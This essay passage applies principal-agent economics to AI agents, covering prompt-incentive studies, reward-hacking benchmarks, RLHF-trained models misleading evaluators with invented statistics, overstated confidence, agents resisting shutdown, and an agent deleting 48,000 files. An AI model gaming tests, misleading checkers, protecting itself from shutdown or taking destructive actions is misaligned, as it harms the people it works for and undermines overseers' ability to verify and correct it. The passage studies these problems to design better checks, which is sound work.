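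On the science questions, only 5 of the 40 comparisons with the plain prompt were statistically significant, and the effects were small. On the engineering questions, 10 of 40 were significant. The shutdown threat, written as an email, sharply lowered both Gemini models' engineering scores because the models replied to the email instead of answering the questions. The only notable gain was almost 10 percentage points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, from a story in which the model needs money for its mother's cancer treatment and will earn $1 billion for good work. That prompt also tells the model to complete the task fully, so the money may not explain the gain.

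Accuracy on individual questions rose by as much as 36 percentage points or fell by as much as 35, and Meincke and colleagues found no way to predict which prompt would help with which question. Some of these swings may be due to chance. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 25 attempts will differ by 36 points or more once or twice in a hundred comparisons, and the study included thousands.

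Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, tested 23 mostly newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model made 20 attempts at each of eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work, such as adding numbers, counting the zeros in a table and copying distorted text. Neither promising money for correct answers nor asking the model to behave like a human participant had a detectable effect. According to the project website, a promise that seemed to help a model on one task often seemed to hurt it on another, as would be expected from random variation.

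Extra effort could have made only a limited difference in this experiment. The models got every addition right, but solved only a quarter of the Sudoku puzzles. Belotti and colleagues also set reasoning effort to "high" on models with an adjustable setting and capped every answer at 2,048 tokens, so a reward couldn't have led a model to use much more computation on a question.

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) found in *Motivation in Large Language Models* that such wording has effects, though mostly on other things. They asked five models to rate, from 0 to 100, how motivated they were to do various tasks. The models then did the tasks, and an AI model graded the quality and apparent effort. A sentence promising $1,000 for success raised the reported motivation. When a model could choose between two tasks, it was more likely to pick one that came with a promise of money or a threat of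 punishment. A person might well avoid a task that came with a threat, so perhaps the models treated both the promise and the threat as signs that the task was important.

Neither promises nor threats reliably improved the models' work. But when the prompt called the task meaningless or too hard to be worth trying, the models wrote shorter answers and got lower grades for effort and quality.

All three studies found that promised rewards don't reliably improve performance. They differ on whether motivational wording has any effect, probably because they measured different things. The first two used questions with one right answer, while Nahum and colleagues included open-ended work such as creative writing, where a model can visibly do less. Their discouraging prompt also said there was "no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction, and developers train models to follow instructions.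 If a model already makes its usual effort by default, a prompt can lower that effort more easily than raise it.

A threat of rejection may still help if it contains useful information. A firm that writes "We will reject the module unless it handles partial refunds" tells the coding agent what it will test, but stating the requirement without the threat would probably work as well. Meincke and colleagues likewise recommend simple, clear instructions.

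### Following a payoff rule

Some models follow payoffs closely in economic games, where the payoffs determine which choice is best. A tip for answering a physics question is different because it doesn't change which answer is right.

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) built a game in which useful effort mainly benefits someone else. Two agents must each choose among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. An agent can either answer a question of its own for 0.35 points or pay a fee *k* to learn which option is unsafe for the other agent and post a warning.

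In one version, a script plays the other agent, and a search always earns the team a reward worth 1 point in total. The model being tested receives a share α of that reward, so searching pays off for it only if

α > 0.35 + *k*.

With a fee of 0.10, a model that gets half the reward gains 0.05 by searching, and one that gets 40% loses 0.05. In both cases, the two agents together gain well over the fee from the search. The model with the 40% share still has an incentive to skip it, just as the contractor has an incentive to rush the tax module.

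Each model made 3,015 decisions, with nine different fees. The table shows how often three of them searched when the choice was close.

| Model | Searching loses 0.05 | No difference | Searching gains 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | over 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |

Two other models, Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Fable 5, searched more than half the time regardless of the payoffs. Fable searched in 98% of the decisions where searching lost it points, although it answered every test question about the payoffs correctly. In some explanations, it acknowledged the loss but gave priority to keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice. Opus was less consistent than it appears in the table. It searched in 46% of all the decisions where searching lost points, far more often than when the loss was only 0.05.

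Fable behaved very differently when models played both roles and had to search, warn and choose for themselves. It searched 56% of the time when searching was free, but only 6% when there was a fee of 0.15. Testing only one version would have given a misleading picture of how the model responds to costs.

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, also found large differences between models. In standard economic games, GPT-4o cooperated too much and responded only weakly to incentives, while o3-mini, which is trained to reason before it answers, came closer to maximizing its payoff.

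In games like these, the payoffs are only numbers in a prompt, and nothing happens to a model that loses points. Some models can evidently work out a stated payoff rule and act on it. This ability could matter when a firm asks a model to run a business or negotiate a contract. But it doesn't follow that the model would take more care over a tax module if the firm could refuse to pay for it.

### Rejection as a training signal

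Training can make a model more careful without any promise of payment. Suppose an AI company has its coding model write 100 tax modules. The model tests the awkward cases in 20 of them but not in the other 80. As in the earlier example, the check passes 90% of careful modules and 40% of careless ones.

1. The check accepts 18 careful modules and 32 careless ones, and refuses the other 50.
2. The company gives each accepted module a reward of 1 and each refused module a reward of 0. In the simplest method, it then trains the model to imitate only the accepted ones.
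3. Careful work makes up 18 of the 50 accepted modules. If the model imitates them faithfully, the share of careful work in its next batch rises from 20% to 36%.
4. The company repeats the process. After four rounds, the model works carefully about 86% of the time.

Each round multiplies the odds of careful work by *p*/*q* = 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, the same likelihood ratio that determined the human contractor's rent. With the noisier check, the ratio is only 1.4, and the probability of careful work reaches just 49% after four rounds. A noisier check therefore slows a model's training, just as it raises the cost of motivating a human agent.

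Many reinforcement learning methods, which train models on rewards, compare each attempt with the average of other attempts at the same task. They make better-than-average attempts more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely, so a rejected attempt makes the model less likely to act the same way again.

The model doesn't need to want the reward, or even have any information about it, for this process to work. A plant breeder who keeps seeds only from the tallest plants gets taller plants in much the same way. The simple algorithm that played the provider for Sreenivas and Larson also learned by repeating whatever had been rewarded, and there is no reason to think it wanted money. The forum post *alignment as equilibrium design* similarly applies the economist Gary Becker's theory of crime to AI. In Becker's theory, offenders weigh the gain from a crime against the expected punishment,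 but the post doesn't assume that language models consciously deliberate in this way.

The extra computing that a careful module uses matters only if the company deducts it from the reward. Suppose the deduction is 0.6. Careful modules then receive an average reward of 0.3 and careless ones 0.4, so training that favours higher rewards will favour carelessness. Careful work receives a higher average reward only if the deduction is below *p* − *q*, or 0.5. The same threshold would apply to a contractor paid a fee of 1, but the contractor can read the contract and change plans the same day, while the model changes only through training. If the model never tests the awkward cases, the check has no careful modules to select.

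Even successful training doesn't show what a model has learned to pursue. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares the reward in training to an incomplete contract, which can't cover every situation, and concludes that we can't be sure what a trained agent is optimizing. Selection favours any behaviour that passes the check, even if nobody intended it. In Malenfant's game, an automatic method rewrote Muse's instructions to raise its score. Team success rose from 22% to 100% while searches fell from 51% to 0.3%, because the new instructions exploited the fact that the unsafe options followed a pattern.

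The firm's refusal of a module can affect the AI system's training only if the AI company learns of the refusal, identifies the attempt that caused it and includes it in a later round of training. A customer who quietly deletes a bad module and asks for another may leave no usable signal.

### When an agent keeps its record

A rejection can affect a persistent agent's next job. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* proposes software that would raise or lower an agent's computing budget and permissions according to its verified results. Such a reward or loss counts as an incentive only if the principal can set it, it depends on verified results, and it changes what the agent can do or what it gets. A budget that the agent can't use doesn't meet the third condition.

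The proposal relies on a familiar idea about repeated work, that an agent will take care now to keep earning bonuses later. Suppose care costs an agent 10, each success earns a bonus of 15, and the agent gets no more bonuses after its first failure. With the usual chances of passing, a careful agent expects 3.5 from a single job and a careless one expects 6. An agent that the firm resets after every job has no later bonuses to lose, so it does better by being careless. The paper's formula implies that an agent that persists across jobs does better by being careful if its next job counts for at least 42% as much as the current one. But the formula assumes that careless work always ends the bonuses and careful work never does. With the same chances of passing as in the single job, the threshold is 62.5%.

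The paper then simulates an agent over thousands of tasks. The agent's permissions range from level 0, where it can only read files, to level 4, where it can spend money and sign documents. The principal's return is the value of successful work divided by the cost of the resources used. For each setting, the table gives the elasticity of the return, which is the percentage change in the return when that setting alone changes by 1%.

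| Setting | Change | Effect on return | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for success | 0.50 to 0.75 | +1.7% | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.09) |
| Base pay | 0.020 to 0.030 | −0.3% | 0.00 (−0.04 to 0.03) |
| Weight on future jobs | 0.50 to 0.75 | −0.8% | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.02) |
| Permissions raised | 3.6 to 4.0 | +5.0% | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.77) |
| Permissions cut | 3.6 to 1.0 | −74.6% | 1.03 (1.00 to 1.05) |

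The effects of pay are indistinguishable from zero, while the effects of permissions are large. The paper attributes the weak effect of pay to the simulated agent already making an effort. But this agent is a set of equations, not a language model, and its designer chose how strongly it responds to a bonus.

In the simulation, permissions affect the return partly because an agent can't complete a task that requires more authority than it has. Cutting its permissions therefore lowers the return even if the agent doesn't respond to incentives. This punishment also hurts the principal, who loses three-quarters of the return. If a firm rejects a module and then stops its coding agent from running code, the agent's later modules may be worse.

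The same paper reports 240 runs with two real models on 60 tasks, such as scheduling meetings and answering questions about documents. One prompt included the warning "your bonus and continued employment depend on demonstrating success". The success rate was 87% with this warning and 90% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The success rate rose to 100% when the software sent the more valuable tasks to a stronger model, allowed more computation and allowed a second try after a failure. All of the improvement came from 15 scheduling tasks, and the new arrangement cost 4.8 times as much. A stronger model and a second try would help even if neither model responded to incentives. The runs didn't test whether an agent works more carefully after losing permissions, or to avoid losing them.

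An agent that did respond in this way would create a new danger. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* warns that if continued operation is valuable to an agent, it loses something by being shut down, and a capable agent may learn to protect itself. The paper suggests granting little authority at first, never relying on the agent's own reports, and making resets easy. However, easy resets also weaken the incentive.

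### Who should face the penalty?

Kolt argues in *Governing AI Agents* (2026) that the usual ways of controlling human agents may fail with AI agents. Incentive pay relies on self-interest, which software may not have. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that "robots don't necessarily care about money" and will maximize whatever their programmers tell them to. Developers might be able to give an agent a financial interest, but that would create the conflict of interest that contracts and agency law are meant to solve.

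Kolt also argues that incentives often address the wrong problem. An AI agent often does harm because it can't do the job, rather than out of disloyalty, as a human agent may. If a customer-service agent gives the wrong refund policy in an unfamiliar case, offering it a bonus won't give it the knowledge it lacks.

Monitoring AI agents is also difficult because they may work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow, and some of their jobs, such as running an online shop, are hard to evaluate. People would also be supervising systems built to outperform them. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they might have the same weaknesses. Kolt does see some advantages over human agents, because AI agents can keep detailed records of what they do and researchers can run experiments on them that they couldn't run on people.

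Penalties are also hard to apply. Fines, prison and disgrace have no obvious effect on software. Switching an agent off can be expensive for a business that depends on it, and an agent designed to value its own freedom might resist.

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen are more optimistic. They model an AI agent as maximizing the user's payment minus the cost of doing the work, and acknowledge that this partly conflates the agent with its provider. They defend this by arguing that most providers are profit-seeking companies whose agents probably reflect the same trade-off, by design or through training. They also accept that it's less clear how AI agents respond to incentives than how people do, and that the response depends on training.

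The prompt experiments provide little evidence that a model works harder for money. But Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen's approach doesn't require this if the company is the agent and uses the software to do its work, as in contracts that pay providers for results.

Treating the provider as the agent also answers much of Kolt's point about competence. A bonus can't make a given model more capable, but it can give a company a reason to supply a more capable one. Similarly, a provider that loses its fee whenever its coding agent mishandles partial refunds can switch to a better model, add its own tests or turn down tax work.

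The approach is weaker when the provider neither chose the agent's behaviour nor knows how to change it. The provider can infer from a lost fee that something went wrong, but not which learned behaviour caused it. A provider that runs another company's model may be able to replace the model but not retrain it, so the loss reaches someone who can retrain it only through a second contract.

Kolt's proposals also put pressure on people and companies. He suggests dividing liability for harm among developers, deployers and users according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. He warns against simply copying the traditional rule that a principal's liability depends on how much it controls the agent, because operators could then escape liability by controlling their AI agents less. A right to reject avoids that problem, at least as far as the fee is concerned,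 because a provider whose work fails the check isn't paid, however little it controlled the agent.

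## How do bad results from AI agents get accepted?

A provider that loses its fee when work fails the check still collects the fee when bad work passes, so each false acceptance rewards work the principal wanted to discourage. If the firm accepts a tax module that only looks finished, the contractor learns that it can save money by skipping careful work. An AI company that trains its coding model on accepted modules, including this one, makes the model more likely to write others that only look finished.

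The check in the earlier training example favoured careful work, but it can also favour a trick. Suppose 1% of the model's modules calculate no tax and instead contain a list of the firm's 200 test orders with the expected answers, so they always pass. If genuine modules pass 60% of the time, each round of training multiplies the odds that a module uses the trick by 1/0.6, and after ten rounds 63% of modules use it. If genuine modules pass 90% of the time, only 3% do. The trick spreads fastest on hard tasks, where genuine attempts often fail.

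### Passing the tests without doing the job

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend, such as copying the expected answers from the tests. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts planted in them, and AI judges decided whether each submitted solution involved reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, at 20.8%. All but two of the agents had rates above 50%. A prompt that asked for valid work lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points. The researchers built these tasks to tempt the agents, so everyday rates are probably lower.

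The rate also depends on what the judges count. In one task the data contained no pattern to learn, and the judges found reward hacking in only 16.3% of cases. The agents had often read the test answers and used them to compare candidate models, but the judges had instructions to ignore this if it left no trace in the submitted solution.

Unclear instructions seem to make the problem much worse. In *EvilGenie* (2025), three commercial coding agents wrote the test answers directly into their programs on at most about 2% of clearly stated problems, but on 22% to 44% of ambiguous ones. When a description doesn't specify what a program should do, the tests are the best available guide to what the principal will accept. A clear specification is therefore an easy defence. *EvilGenie* also found less reward hacking in Anthropic's more recent reasoning models, but couldn't rule out that they still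 did it on harder tasks. The high rate for Opus 4.6, a later Anthropic model, on *BAITBENCH*'s quite different tasks suggests that this caution was reasonable.

A program can also pass the visible tests and be useless even if the agent didn't cheat. *SpecBench* (2026) asked coding agents to build larger systems, showed them one set of tests and withheld another that combined several features. One system passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Some agents had memorized the visible tests, but more often the program handled each feature separately and failed when a test combined them. For example, a tax module might handle partial refunds and foreign deliveries correctly but fail on a partial refund for a foreign delivery.

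*Countdown-Code* (2026) likewise warns that failing hidden tests isn't by itself evidence of reward hacking. It counted as hacking only solutions that copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers designed to pass them. The firm loses the same amount either way, but the remedy differs. If the agent missed some combinations, the firm should add tests that include them, but an agent that memorizes tests will memorize the new ones too if it can see them.

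### Code that maintainers wouldn't merge

Even a program that does the job may be unacceptable to the people who have to look after it. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, tested this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real open-source projects. An automatic grader runs tests on each proposed fix. For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. (A *PR*, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program, and merging it means accepting it.)

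The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them, which shows how much reviewers' verdicts vary. After adjusting for this, METR still found that maintainers would refuse about half of the AI fixes that had passed the tests. Some didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which tests of behaviour don't detect.

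The same thing happens when an employer pays people only for what it can measure. If the firm paid $100 for every fix that passed the tests but could use only half of them, each usable fix would cost $200, and the firm would also have to spend time finding out which fixes were usable. The contracts that Saig and colleagues calculated from software tests would have this problem because they count passing the full set of tests as success.

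METR's result probably overstates the gap for current agents. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Each model also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer normally revises a change after a maintainer comments on it. Better instructions might prevent many of the complaints about style.

Tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers often write tests to confirm one specific change, so the tests can fail a different solution that also meets the description. When METR ran a smaller check of fixes that the grader had rejected, maintainers would have accepted one for only 1 of 27 problems. False rejection was a much smaller problem than false acceptance on this benchmark, but people had already screened its tests for unfairness.

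### Learning to convince people

Companies often train a model by collecting people's ratings of answers, training a second model to predict those ratings, and using the predictions as the reward. This method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), rewards a wrong answer as much as a right one if raters like both equally.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how training on human feedback affects people's ability to check a model's work. They trained small models, with about 7 billion parameters, to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Paid evaluators judged the models' answers from before and after training. The evaluators had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

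| Task | Source of the reward in training | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong results accepted before training | Wrong results accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41% | 65% |
| Questions | Users' general preferences between chatbots | 9.4 | 47% | 70% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 30% | 48% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After training, their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, a model supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree.

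The programming result shows the risk of relying on a quick test. Wen and colleagues had noticed that evaluators wrote two or three simple tests for each program, so they used two simple tests in place of human approval during training. The trained model's wrong programs could then pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, even though the model had never seen them. The programs had also become harder to read, so evaluators relied on their tests even more.

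The evaluators tried as hard after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on questions both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Wen and colleagues also rewarded models for being correct instead of for winning approval. Those models got better at the tasks and misled people far less often, so the flaw was in the reward, not the training method.

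A principal who pays by results must pay more for careful work when errors are more convincing. Suppose care costs the agent 10, careful work passes 90% of the time and careless work is always wrong. If the checker accepts 41% of wrong results, the principal must offer a fee of about 20 to make care worthwhile for the agent. If it accepts 65%, the fee must be 40.

Nobody asked these models to deceive anyone, which made the problem harder to detect from their internal activity. A technique that looks there for signs of bad behaviour had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' model. The experiment doesn't measure how large the effect is in today's much bigger models, or with checkers who have a day instead of ten minutes, but training on approval still rewards any error that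 the people giving approval tend to miss.

### Confidence that buys approval

An agent can also win approval by overstating its confidence. Suppose the firm asks a coding agent for the probability that its module is correct, and installs the module without further review if the number is high enough. The firm gains 6 from installing a correct module, loses 4 from installing a faulty one, and neither gains nor loses if it refuses. It breaks even on installing the module when the probability that it is correct is 0.4, because 0.4 × 6 = 0.6 × 4.

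*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) analyses an agent that gains from both accurate reports and approval. Under a common scoring rule, misreporting lowers the agent's score, on average, by the square of the gap between the reported and true probabilities. In the paper's example, approval is worth 0.09 on the same scale, so the agent is willing to exaggerate by up to 0.3, since 0.3² = 0.09.

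If the firm approves any module reported to have at least a 40% chance of being correct, an agent whose module has a 15% chance will report 40%. The firm ends up installing every module with more than a 10% chance. If all true probabilities are equally common, these mistakes reduce the firm's gain by a quarter compared with choosing perfectly.

The firm can solve this by raising the bar to 0.7. Only an agent with a true probability of at least 0.4 now finds it worthwhile to claim 0.7, so the firm approves exactly the modules it wants. In general, the right bar *b* satisfies

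(*b* − break-even probability)² = value of approval.

Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the firm can't both select perfectly and get honest reports. Whenever perfect selection is possible, the best approval rule gives some agents a reason to exaggerate. If the approval threshold is 0.7, every agent whose true probability is between 0.4 and 0.7 reports 0.7. The exaggeration doesn't harm the firm's decision, but it will mislead anyone who uses the reported probability for something else, such as deciding how much insurance to buy.

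A rule that raises the chance of approval more gradually with reported confidence can select just as well if it is steep enough. In the example, a one-percentage-point increase in reported confidence must raise the chance of approval by at least 6.7 points somewhere on the scale. A cautious committee that treats similar reports similarly will approve some bad modules or refuse some good ones.

To set the bar, the firm has to know how much the agent values approval. If the true value is 0.16 instead of 0.09, the bar of 0.7 lets through modules with a 30% chance of being correct. If approval is worth more than 0.36, even requiring the agent to report complete certainty isn't strict enough. The firm could compare reports with outcomes to detect exaggeration, but detecting an average exaggeration of 3 percentage points takes roughly 100 times as many outcomes as detecting one of 30 points.

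This theoretical result assumes that the agent knows its true chance of success and picks the report with the highest payoff. The experiments with games showed that language models follow stated payoffs unevenly. However, a company creates the same conflict if it trains a model with rewards for both accurate confidence and getting its work approved, and that training could produce the exaggeration even if the model never calculates payoffs.

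### When attempts cost almost nothing

An agent can get a bad result accepted by submitting enough of them, even if none exploits the check or persuades anyone. If a worthless submission costs *c* to produce and has a chance *a* of passing, and the payment is *w* if accepted, submitting it is profitable on average when *aw* > *c*.

If a submission has a 2% chance of acceptance and acceptance pays 20, the submitter earns 0.39 on average when the work costs 0.01 to produce, but loses 0.60 on average when it costs 1. Until recently, writing a plausible report or program took hours, which discouraged people from submitting work that was unlikely to be accepted. AI has removed almost all of that effort for many kinds of work.

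If a check wrongly accepts 2% of bad results, fifty independent bad attempts have a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64% chance of producing at least one acceptance. The same arithmetic applies when a coding agent keeps trying until its work passes. An automatic test may always give the same verdict on the same file, but the agent can change the file between attempts. If the task is beyond the agent's ability, only an error in the check can lead to an acceptance.

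The principal loses much more than the submitter gains. If each check costs 2, the principal spends 100 checking fifty worthless submissions and makes an average of 20 in undeserved payments. The submitter's average profit is 19.50.

A deposit *d* that the submitter loses on rejection removes the profit if

*aw* − *c* − (1 − *a*)*d* = 0.

Here the deposit *d* is 0.39/0.98, or about 0.40. A submitter whose work passes 90% of the time loses only 0.04 on average. The deposit doesn't cover the 2 that each check costs, but it should greatly reduce the number of worthless submissions.

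### curl stops paying for bug reports

curl is a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. From 2019 it paid outsiders who reported security flaws. As its founder, Daniel Stenberg, explains in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), this *bug bounty* paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each. Even a 2% chance of $1,150 is worth $23, far more than it costs to have a language model write a report. In earlier years, over 15% of the reports had described a real vulnerability. In 2025, fewer than 5% did, and some of the others took a long time to disprove.

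According to the technology news site LWN, the project first asked reporters whether they had used AI. Three or four admitted it before people stopped doing so. The project banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Publicly shaming them worked somewhat better, though not well enough.

At the end of January 2026, the project stopped paying for reports, which set the monetary part of *w* in the formula to zero. Reports fell substantially within weeks, although the project had also moved to a different reporting website. The project returned to the original site in March, still without paying. By April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, but 15–16% of them described confirmed vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). In October, Stenberg wrote that invented reports had been "practically gone" since the spring (2026, *ignore the slop*).

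Better AI tools probably explain much of this apparent success for the theory. Many other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend, and not all of them had just ended a bounty. Payment doesn't fully explain the original flood of reports either, since bounty programmes for Ruby, Node and Rails kept paying throughout 2025 without a similar rise. The volume of reports at curl doubled after the payments stopped, so reporters must have also wanted something else, perhaps recognition or safer software.

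The reports curl receives now are harder to deal with than the earlier junk, because a team can safely discard an invented report, but ignoring an accurate one leaves users exposed. Somebody therefore has to read them all, and during one stretch in October about ten arrived each day. The project has also limited each contributor to two open proposals for code changes at a time, with or without AI, according to Stenberg's weekly report of October 24, 2026. It wants people to finish each change properly before they send more.

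### A cap on papers

arXiv is a free online archive where scientists post papers, usually before journals have reviewed them. Volunteer moderators screen the submissions. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that the latter generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

The archive first tried a penalty, announcing in May 2026 that it would ban researchers for one year if they submitted careless AI-generated material (Cole, 2026, 404 Media). A ban works like a deposit, except that the author loses access instead of money. A 2% chance of a ban would deter a worthless submission from an author who values a year of posting at 20 on the earlier scale, but the chance would have to be 39% for an author who values it at 1. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content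 “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) quotes a sceptic who doubted that the staff could find enough offenders at this scale.

On October 1, the archive limited everyone to two submissions a month, which Boboris calls a stopgap. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the policy, notes that rejected submissions count towards the limit. The cap therefore works a little like a deposit for a scientist with three papers ready, who loses a useful slot by submitting a bad one, but not for someone with nothing else to submit.

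The cap didn't reduce total submissions in its first month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports about 42,000 new papers in October. Submissions might have risen further without the cap, but there are good reasons to expect its effect to be weak. Just 21,000 people submitting two papers each would produce that total. The blogger telescoper (2026) also points out that the limit applies only to the author who submits a paper, so members of a large group can take turns.

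Avasthi mainly objects that the cap makes the pace of published science depend on how much time volunteers have. A scientist who uses AI to produce five sound papers in a month has to hold three back, just like someone with five worthless ones. The archive can apply the rule without judging any paper's quality, so the rule takes little work to run but is unfair to productive authors.

### Three times as much code to review

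People inside a company can overload reviewers with work without bad intentions. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output by merged code changes per engineer, so it was counting acceptances. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

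The company roughly reached its target after ten months. The number of proposed changes grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that received a substantive human review fell from 39% to 21%, and the share that a person approved without comment doubled. Automated review took over much of the reviewing.

These figures suggest that reviewers were overwhelmed and hadn't stopped trying. If the figures all cover the same period, substantive reviews rose by about two-thirds in total and by about 11% per reviewer. But changes without such a review quadrupled.

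He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and follow-up fixes stayed flat. Perhaps the code was good enough to need less review, or the automated reviewers caught most errors. But developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, and fewer people were reading the code. The measures also miss slow damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain. The company was unusually keen on AI and didn't limit its use, so other companies may see smaller increases.

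### Deposits, caps and better checks

The worthless submission in the earlier calculation passes 2% of the time, while a module that copies its answers from the tests might pass 90%. A remedy that stops one may not stop the other. The table compares remedies for both, again assuming a payment of 20 and a cost of 0.01 per attempt.

| Remedy | Junk that passes 2% of the time | Trick that passes 90% of the time | Main cost |
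|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | 0.40 removes the profit | It takes 180 to remove the profit | Handling payments, and losses for honest people with bad luck |
| Two attempts instead of fifty | Chance of an acceptance falls from 64% to 4% | Chance of an acceptance is still 99% | Holds back honest people with many good results |
| Reputation | Works if a rejection costs 0.40 in future work | Works only if a rejection costs 180 | Shuts out newcomers |
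| Hidden tests that catch nine tricks in ten | Depends on the tests | Chance of passing falls to 9% | Writing the tests and keeping them secret, and false rejections |
| Checking the reasoning | Adds work to each check | Can expose a trick that the result conceals | Reading time |

An agent loses its deposit when the checker rejects its work, so a deposit can't deter bad work that the checker rarely rejects. A deposit of 180 would also drive away honest agents, because an agent whose work passes 90% of the time would lose 18 per job on average, nearly the entire payment. If hidden tests first cut the trick's chance of passing to 9%, a deposit of about 2 is enough.

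Stenberg considered charging curl's reporters a small fee but decided ending the bounty was better. Collecting money from people in many countries is complicated, disputed payments create more work, and the fee would deter some people with real findings. A refundable deposit would have the same practical problems. It would be easier on a platform that already handles both sides' money, but whoever keeps the deposits must not also decide on rejections.

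A cap is simpler because nobody has to handle money or assess anyone's record. But each worthless attempt still earns 0.39 on average, so submitters have an incentive to get round the cap. Reputation can remove that profit, and Stenberg has asked for reporting systems that use an account's age and its owner's behaviour towards other projects. Caps and reputation both fail if people can easily open new accounts. A platform can make that harder, for example by checking documents, but then an honest newcomer with one good bug report may not bother to submit it.

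Hidden tests work best against agents that memorize the visible ones. They don't detect clumsy code, and a predictable hidden test may add little, as the programs that passed Wen and colleagues' evaluators showed. Each verdict also gives an agent a little information about the tests, so a principal who allows unlimited resubmissions will eventually need new ones. The principal must also make sure that every hidden requirement follows from the specification, to avoid rejecting good work that took another approach.

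A principal can also check how the agent reached its result by reading its logs or having another model read them. In *BAITBENCH*'s task with no pattern to learn, only the record of the work could reveal that agents had looked at the test answers. Reading every step brings back much of the work of monitoring, so a principal might again examine only a sample of the results that pass.

An agent's explanation can mislead the checker just as its result can. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the model's arguments made evaluators worse at judging after the model was trained. If the AI company rewards explanations that pass inspection, training will favour explanations that look good to the inspector, whether or not they describe what the agent did. A log of the files an agent opened is harder to fake than an account of its reasons, provided the agent can't edit the log.

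## Which harms does rejection come too late to prevent?

Rejecting a result doesn't undo what the agent did to produce it. Suppose the firm has a perfect check and refuses a bad tax module within a minute of delivery. It keeps its $10,000 and installs nothing faulty, but if the coding agent deleted a month of orders while testing the module, those orders are still gone.

A coding agent often works inside the principal's systems, with access to the principal's files and passwords, so it can do harm unrelated to the quality of the module. This risk was smaller with a contractor that worked in its own office and sent over a file, since a careless programmer there would mostly damage the contractor's own data.

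| Harm during the work | Example | What the firm can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted data | The agent clears the wrong folder | Restore whatever a separate backup holds |
| Leaked secrets | The agent sends customer records to an outside service | Change passwords, but not recall the records |
| Money spent | The agent buys the wrong software licence | Ask for a refund |
| Harm to third parties | The agent emails false tax bills to customers | Apologize, correct the bills and perhaps pay compensation |

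Other defects are already in the module when the firm accepts it but appear only later. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of an agent that completes its task properly but also plants a hidden weakness for someone to exploit. A better check at delivery might find that weakness, but no check at that point can prevent damage the agent has already done.

### 48,000 files in under two minutes

In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code to rebuild a test copy of software for analysing stock options. The agent was supposed to copy the files it needed, then correct and test the copies without changing the originals. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), which draws on the developer's Reddit post, this was the last of eleven recovery tasks, and the first ten had gone well.

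The test copy contained 614 folders that were really pointers to the developer's working files. While clearing out the copy, the agent followed the pointers and deleted what it found there. It removed about 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300 were meant to go. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that this took just over 100 seconds. The agent also damaged the developer's Git repository, which stores earlier versions of files. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents.

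The agent itself reported the damage. A final check that looked only at the test copy might have missed it. Comparing the working files with an earlier list would have revealed the damage, but too late to save the files.

The ten earlier successes were also weak evidence that the eleventh task was safe. If each task had a 5% chance of ending this way, ten in a row would still go well about 60% of the time.

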